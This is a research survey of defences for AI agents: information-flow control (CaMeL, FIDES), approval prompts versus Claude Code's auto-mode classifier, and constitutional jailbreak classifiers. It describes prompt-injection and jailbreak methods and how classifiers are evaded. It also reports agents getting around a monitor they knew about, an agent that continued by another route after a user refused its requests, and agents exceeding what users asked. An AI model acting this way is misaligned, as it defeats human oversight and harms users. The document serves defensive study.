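Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because the contents of a stranger's email should seldom determine which actions the assistant takes. But they point out that if the user replies to an attacker's email, hidden text in that email could make the assistant search for sensitive information and conceal it in the reply. A rule about recipients alone wouldn't prevent this, because the user chose the recipient.

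They support the patterns with ten case studies rather than measurements, and three of the researchers also worked on CaMeL. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a related design in which models without privileges convert risky text into structured data with no free text, and privileged agents act only on that data. Red Hat warns that developers have to build a custom version for each application, and that agents sometimes do worse because the conversion removes context they needed.

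### Labels for trust and secrecy

Closing the gap in the email reply requires a rule about who may read what. *Information-flow control*, an older security technique, provides one. Software labels each piece of data, combines the labels when it combines the data, and checks them before an action.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from an untrusted source is also untrusted. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. Only someone who may read both sources may read a result based on the two:

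readers of the result = readers of A ∩ readers of B

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to have the figures yet, has asked about them. Any reply the agent writes after reading both messages has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have replied on its own. The same rule would catch an attacker who tried to extract other people's mail through a reply.

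FIDES also differs from CaMeL in that its main model plans one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data under a name and shows the model only the name. The model can still read the data if needed, but FIDES then treats everything the model has read so far as untrusted, and its policies may then block consequential actions.

This helps with tasks in which the next step depends on what an email says. Suppose the user wants the assistant to create a calendar event if one of three emails asks for a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the main model reads that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and the names, and FIDES passes them to the calendar tool without showing them to the main model. A stranger can still cause a false calendar event, but a yes or no cannot carry new instructions.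 A policy has to permit this exception, because the yes or no comes from untrusted text.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, a travel service, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email and a calendar. It has 97 ordinary tasks, and testers can place injections in the data the agent reads. A program then checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

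Costa and colleagues ran an ordinary agent and FIDES on GPT-4o, each with and without policies. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
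| Ordinary, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies stopped every attack on both agents. Costa and colleagues report that when both agents had policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the ordinary agent. But it completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, with average task completion across the four environments falling from about 84% to 50%. Better models reduce the loss. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

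The perfect security score also depended on unusually good labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a developer whose agent reads a real mailbox doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear.

CaMeL's published results show a smaller loss. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

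CaMeL looked less useful in an independent test. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the models it also caused the largest drop in tasks completed when there was no attack. Ma and colleagues had built one of the competing defences, so they had no reason to exaggerate CaMeL's security.

Differences in set-up probably explain part of the disagreement about how much the design reduces performance. The 77% comes from o3, a strong reasoning model, while Ma and colleagues mostly tested smaller models, which may write worse programs. Tool descriptions matter too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the model needs a description of each tool's output format because it has to write code to handle the output before seeing any. AgentDojo doesn't supply these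 descriptions, so someone must add them once for each set of tools.

### Do these designs survive adaptive attacks?

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested most of these designs against fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues left designs with a fixed plan out of their adaptive tests.

Ma and colleagues did include such designs. Their attacking program rewrote each injection over six rounds, guided only by whether earlier versions had worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the classifier PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks but let 28.0% of the adapted ones succeed. CaMeL's design gives it an advantage here, because new wording may fool a model but doesn't change the record of where the text came from. However, six rounds is a short attack, and the program mostly searched for better wording rather than mistakes in a policy.

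Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task. Because an attacker could try to manipulate that model too, the researchers disguised malicious actions as harmless, authorised steps to persuade it to allow them. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the disguised attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with it. The researchers acknowledge that the disguise may just have made the attack less persuasive to the agent. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools of this kind, and they tested only one style of adaptive attack on a small model.

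Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% in that test. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the reduction was at most 7 percentage points. A developer therefore can't tell from a published score for a different model how much such a defence will reduce task completion.

### When the content has to decide the next step

An assistant told to "do everything on my to-do list" cannot plan its actions until it has read the list. Ma and colleagues found that such requests are also the most dangerous. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside content, and in 43.3% to 63.9% when the request was more specific.

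How much this matters depends on the job. Costa and colleagues found that what the agent reads determines its next step in 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks but in about 44% of its banking tasks. Many of those banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES is supposed to block the payment in such a case because the file is untrusted, but the user's task still fails. An email assistant that summarises and forwards messages would be affected much less.

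Planning ahead is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. The resulting programs average 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 tool calls on AgentDojo. The model has to write a branch for each thing that might appear on the screen, and the average program contains about 40 branches.

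### Policies that people have to write

A wrong policy is dangerous because the interpreter will enforce it every time. Willison, who is enthusiastic about CaMeL, says expecting ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous". After two decades in application security, he still finds Amazon's permission system hard to master. He hopes for well-chosen defaults. If a cautious policy requires the user's approval for every doubtful step, the user may start approving everything.

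Software can check a plan against a policy before the plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's rule that nobody may cut a computer off from the network without approval. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only at the last step, after the earlier work was done. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, turns the planned program into a simplified model, searches every path through it for violations, and sends any it finds to the planning model so that it can revise the plan. CaMeLoT treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans. It also cannot check whether the policy is sensible.

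No such policy can prevent every harm. Wang and colleagues point out that several individually permitted data transfers can add up to one that nobody intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can do damage through tool arguments even if the agent never follows an outside instruction. Private information can also leak indirectly if an outsider can observe which steps a program takes or whether it stops with an error. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against CaMeL. CaMeL is also not designed to stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary.

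### Use in products

By 2026, information-flow control had reached some developer tools, though mostly as an experiment. In May, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A hostile report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post its contents in a public comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file, but labels the contents private and blocks the comment.

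The announcement also shows how hard it is to state a policy precisely. In one passage, FIDES refuses to post any comment while the agent has untrusted text in its context. In the worked example, it blocks the comment only because the agent has read private data. Under that narrower rule, a hostile report could still make the agent post a false but harmless-looking comment in public.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has similar protection behind an experimental setting, but only for selected tools. GitHub's connector for agents can label files from public projects as untrusted and those from private projects as trusted. This default is reasonable, but it fails if an employee copies hostile text into a private project.

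Google Cloud has adopted a related idea in its platform for company agents, which checks each proposed tool call against the user's intent and rules written in plain language, according to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. If a model interprets those rules, the check is still probabilistic, unlike a comparison of labels.

Labels also have to last as long as the data does. *SPA* (2026) extends information-flow control to agents that keep results between requests, so text from a stranger's email would still count as untrusted when the agent used it again a week later. In Microsoft's library, developers have to add labels to each data source themselves. The library treats a tool without labels as trusted and public, so if a developer forgets to label the tool that reads email, a stranger's message is treated as trusted, just like the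 company's own data. Microsoft is asking developers whether it should reverse that default.

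## Is human approval a dependable backstop, or does an automated check do better?

Many of the limits described so far leave the final decision to the user. CaMeL can request the user's approval before sending mail to an address that came from an email, a policy engine can do the same for an unusual recipient, and Meta's Rule of Two allows a riskier agent if a person approves its actions.

Asking the user for approval makes sense because the user often has information that no program has, such as whether Maria really has a new address. An approval prompt also comes before the harm and takes little work to build. The application pauses before a risky tool call, describes it and goes ahead only if the user agrees. Anthropic launched Claude Code with this design. The agent could read files freely but needed permission to change a file, run a command or use the network.

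A prompt prevents harm only if the user reads it, understands it and has enough information to notice the problem.

### What developers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (some gave more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee found careful reading exhausting, and another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool.

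The respondents were much firmer about certain requests. Of those surveyed, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a machine, and 23.4% would never let it delete anything. The email assistant would be ruled out for the 58.9% who would never grant access to email or other personal information.

These answers come from volunteers, many recruited through the researchers' own contacts and social media. People also tend to overstate how careful they are, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful. Developers don't need a prompt for permissions they would always refuse. Someone who would never grant administrative control, for example, can block it once in the agent's settings instead of having to refuse it every time.

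### What people approve

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to a later figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But many users were clearly trying to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

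To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

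In two smaller studies, people stopped more unauthorized actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The table shows the results for people who had to decide on every action and saw an ordinary prompt.

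| Study | People | Bad requests each person saw | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

The frequency of bad requests probably explains part of the difference. People who see one in every two requests have a reason to stay alert, while Anthropic's testers saw one among many harmless requests, which is closer to ordinary work. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Developers protecting their own live database might do better, though nobody appears to have measured by how much. Anthropic also published the 13.6% figure to justify replacing manual approval with its own product.

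Some of the approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes. Among participants who reviewed every action themselves, 88.2% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but few people would mind. Only 20.6% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. But 35.3% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same share let it read private messages.

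### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if the prompt describes only the next step. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note from a supplier leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the prompt that the file contains the invoices they wanted to withhold.

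They tested four versions of the prompt, each on 20 people:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
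| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version, which Hossain and colleagues designed, quotes the user's restriction and states that the attachment comes from raw invoices and would go to the auditor. More information clearly helped, but the advantage of their version over the plain log is less certain, because the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points and the margin of error included zero. Neither version did well when the problem depended on several linked steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests under each.

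Better prompts also take longer to read. At 100 requests a day, the shortest version would take about 27 minutes and the last one about 55. A developer who already finds the prompts exhausting is unlikely to spend nearly an hour on them, and nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests would still get through.

Some users can't judge the request however long they look at it, which is why Claude Cowork relies on its virtual machine instead.

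### Asking less often

If people stop reading prompts because there are too many, an obvious remedy is to ask about fewer actions. Claude Code's sandbox does this, reducing prompts by 84%.

Standing rules are another way to reduce approval prompts, but in Yan's study they backfired. Thirty-five participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. However, they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They stopped 39.6% of all unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for people who decided on every action. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, although Yan didn't test this. Some of the difference could also be due to recruitment, because Yan later added participants to this group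 alone.

A third group had help from a language model, which decided eight of the 18 actions by itself and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven actions that went too far. Participants still approved those seven 46.1% of the time, so the combined check stopped only about half of the overreach.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's *auto mode* sends most of its alarms to the agent rather than to the user. It replaces the approval prompt with two guardrails, one on what Claude reads and one on what it does. Anthropic made it the default for individual and small-team plans in August 2026, and by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

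The first guardrail is a classifier that scans whatever a tool returns, such as a web page, a file or the output of a command. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack Claude, the classifier leaves it in place and adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and keep to the user's request.

The second guardrail checks some actions before they run. Claude can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, on the reasoning that developers can review those edits later and undo them with version control. A classifier built on a language model checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes elsewhere on the computer.

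Anthropic runs this classifier in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final verdict. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first had blocked. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

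The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the tools' output, because hostile text usually enters there. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send a file of passwords to an outside address, and Claude follows it. The classifier never receives the page, but it does receive the tool call to send the passwords, along with messages showing that the user never asked for that.

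If Claude tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name Claude looked up from one it guessed.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if it is running unattended.

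This makes false alarms less disruptive, since most lead to one retry and don't interrupt anybody. It also gives an agent more than one chance to get past the check. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, cites a September 2026 benchmark in which agents under ordinary pressure to finish a task tried to get around a monitor they knew about. Some models succeeded in up to 88% of tasks when the best of three attempts was counted. Agents can also work around human refusals. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who had refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route.

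### Anthropic's case for auto mode

Anthropic ran auto mode on the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had seen. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, compared with 13.6% for the testers. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have blocked 89.6%, so having a person click through prompts behind auto mode's classifier would have added almost nothing in this experiment.

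Elsewhere Anthropic gives a catch rate of 83%, based on the 17% miss rate on 52 real cases. This figure and the experiment's result measure different things. In the experiment, the vendor chose commands that were clearly dangerous. In the 52 real cases, Claude had gone too far while trying to help, so the classifier had to decide what the user had agreed to. When it missed a case, it had usually recognised the danger but taken something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes doesn't clearly permit Claude to overwrite their history. Anthropic had also revised the classifier between the two tests. With only 52 cases, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from about 70% to 91%, so there may be no real difference between the two results.

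Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and the customers had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode.

That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the modes for different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless auto-mode sessions than harmless manual ones, auto mode would look safer than it was.

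Two outside organisations tested auto mode by arrangement with Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave some of the successful attacks to Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This slightly overstates the improvement because it includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on, but the results on the unseen attacks are good evidence that the classifier did improve.

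Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 indirect prompt injections ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded, though by the earlier calculation the true success rate could still be as high as 4%.

The zero is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the attacks rarely succeeded even without it. With permission checks switched off and no other safeguards, they succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts on Anthropic's latest models. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the newer ones. The same evaluation gives clearer evidence about the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when Codex had full access, and in 5.83% when the reviewer was on.

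### The replies

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day. But he points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He doubts that any version could protect against a malicious software package that the agent runs while following a project's ordinary set-up instructions. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

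Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in 60–80% of runs, depending on the version, with only five runs of each version. His attack wasn't among Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios, so the two results don't contradict each other. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agrees with Rehberger that the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker is in a sandbox.

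Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. According to Crosley, the company replied that auto mode is a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and egress control. Rehberger thinks this fits badly with advertising a success rate of zero, and he has a point, since a reader of the August announcement could easily take auto mode for a security boundary. But the reply is consistent with Anthropic's earlier description of auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox and no substitute for one.

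In early September, Anthropic reduced what auto mode approves by itself. For example, auto mode no longer approves attempts to get around limits on outgoing data unless the user's settings mark them as expected. Claude Code also began asking before Claude first reads a file outside the project.

### Tests by other researchers

Two university teams have tested auto mode without Anthropic's involvement, and both found that it missed far more on tasks designed to be difficult.

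In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 maintenance requests, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer cluster. The goal was always clear, but the requests often didn't specify exactly which jobs or files they covered, and similar ones nearby were off limits. Claude Code's auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%).

Of those 115 actions, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode doesn't check. Anthropic's reason for this exemption suits source code, but in this test some of the files controlled live jobs and stored data, so an edit could do the same damage as a command. The classifier let through 70.3% of the unsafe actions it examined and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases close to the limit of what the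 user had authorised. They also tested an early version.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) examined a different weakness. A command such as `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it may remove old build results, and in another the source code as well. A person or classifier that sees only the command can't tell which it will do.

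On 682 tasks in which a reasonable request could lead to harm, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. On 102 tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. However, Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an agent model from the Chinese company Z.ai and a classifier model from OpenAI. The software around the agent also differed between the runs with auto mode and those without approval. The results are therefore better evidence about the method of judging a command by its text than about Anthropic's product.

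Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in a disposable copy of the project with no network connection. A model then reads a short report of what changed and decides whether to keep the result. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper and kept the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. Caper also rarely blocked harmless versions of the hidden-tool tasks. These results are strong, but Caper's inventors ran the tests, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew about Caper and could, for instance, delay the harm until after the trial run.

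The method also needs actions that software can undo, so it suits commands that change files but not the sending of email.

### When to ask a person

For a long series of routine requests, the evidence favours the automated check. It doesn't get tired, and in the only large comparison it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. Neither human approval nor an automated check is dependable enough to be the last defence for anything valuable.

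Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, although it found that people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands. An engineer checking one database change is doing something different from a tester facing a sixtieth prompt. None of these studies measured that kind of deliberate review, so the case for it is indirect. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of Claude's plans. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

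Approval is most likely to help when the decision is rare, the action is hard to undo, and the user can understand what will happen. The email assistant archives messages often, and archiving is easy to reverse, so an undo button would protect the user better than a prompt. An unfamiliar script should run in a sandbox because the user can't tell what it will do. Sending an attachment to a new outside address meets all three conditions if such messages are rare. The prompt should then show the full address, the fact that the user has never written to it, the email the attachment came from, and the user's original request. Ordinary code should fill in these details, because a hijacked model could describe the message misleadingly.

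The choice of approver matters too. The employee in Anthropic's phishing exercise, for example, would have been a poor approver. Someone who didn't start the task should approve large payments and transfers of credentials.

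## Where do guardrail classifiers earn their place?

Guardrail classifiers have their best record at stopping chatbots from explaining how to make weapons. A sandbox can't prevent this, because the explanation itself is the harm and the chatbot needs no mailbox, file access or network connection to give it. A company that wants to sell a model with expert knowledge of biology therefore has to train the model to refuse requests for such explanations, and can add a classifier that checks the conversation.

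### Why some misses matter less than others

Anthropic's researchers accept that some attacks will get past a classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aim to prevent *universal jailbreaks*, single methods that get detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. They worry about a non-expert who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. That person needs help with many steps and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a method that occasionally extracts one answer is of limited use.

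A guardrail is more likely to stop an attacker who needs many successes than one who needs only one. Somebody who hijacks an email assistant needs just one of *n* attempts to work, and knows it has worked when the profit forecast arrives. The weapon-maker has to succeed at every one of *n* steps. If each step has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance of completing them all is pⁿ. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, the best participant got fully detailed answers to at most six of ten questions. With a 60% chance at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed help with all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

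Sharma and colleagues use a similar model and call it illustrative. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an attacker may manage with a partial answer or find the missing step in a library. The argument also applies only to harms that need a long series of correct answers.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Training a *constitutional classifier* starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. Other programs then translate and rephrase them, and disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless conversations to reduce false alarms. If a new threat appears, the team can edit the constitution and generate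 new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's input, and the other checked the answer as the main model wrote it, estimating after each token how likely the whole answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the software stopped the answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 people actively took part, spending about 4,720 hours. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One report seemed to succeed at first, but only because a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

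The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This version did not go through the long human test that the prototype did. It was tested only against automated attacks involving questions about chemical weapons, and it blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone.

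### A cheaper design in two stages

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, identified weaknesses in the earlier design. Some attacks scattered a forbidden request through harmless text. Others made the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier never received. The researchers replaced the input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the answer together with the preceding conversation.

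This took 50% more compute to run, so Anthropic divided the work into stages. The first is a *linear probe*, a simple formula that calculates a score from the main model's internal activity. The main model produces that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. If the score is high, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the software combines the two scores. A false alarm from the probe leads only to a second check, so Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low. On live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

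The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious flaw is one that let an attacker get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Added compute, relative to the first system | Serious flaws found | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
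| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. The last system clearly saves a lot of compute, but its gain in security is less certain because attackers found so few flaws. If it were no better than the first system, and attempts were independent, attackers would still have found at most one flaw about 12% of the time.

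The bounty also did not attract the strongest possible attackers. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Red Hat argues that a guardrail has to be either less capable than the main model, and so easier to fool, or just as capable, which makes every prompt slower and more expensive. The staged design avoids much of this dilemma. However, a probe needs access to the main model's internal activity, which developers who use a model through an API don't normally have.

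### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares biological misuse tests on two models released six months apart. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new attack.

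By then the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Seven hours is about one working day for a specialist, which a well-funded group could easily afford. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer, and Anthropic's classifiers are mainly meant to stop novices.

The improvement is uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's red-team lead, the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. In May 2026, the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a single GPT-5.5 jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking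 query OpenAI had supplied.

The institute found that models' capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks in a public contest. It attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences.

Automated attacks may make a classifier's resistance to human attackers less valuable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that learns only from whether the classifier blocks each message. It produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. In more than 3,700 hours of earlier human attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, only one attack had fully succeeded. The automated attack on them cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries. But the method took months to develop, and the institute used accounts that the companies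 had exempted from bans.

### Leading models in 2026

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared the safeguards of four models in July. The researchers work for FAR.AI, a non-profit that has also tested Anthropic's classifiers for the company. Their program combined known jailbreak techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and experts assembled another 500. The researchers counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects, such as biological weapons or hacking.

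| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last two estimates, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are lower limits because the researchers found no universal jailbreak from which to calculate a cost. They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, although such attacks had already beaten the earlier classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The zeros are good evidence of protection against somebody who copies known techniques from the internet, but much weaker evidence of protection against a patient expert. WIRED reported that Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected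 that jailbreaks vary in severity and that the results aren't a full assessment of Gemini's security.

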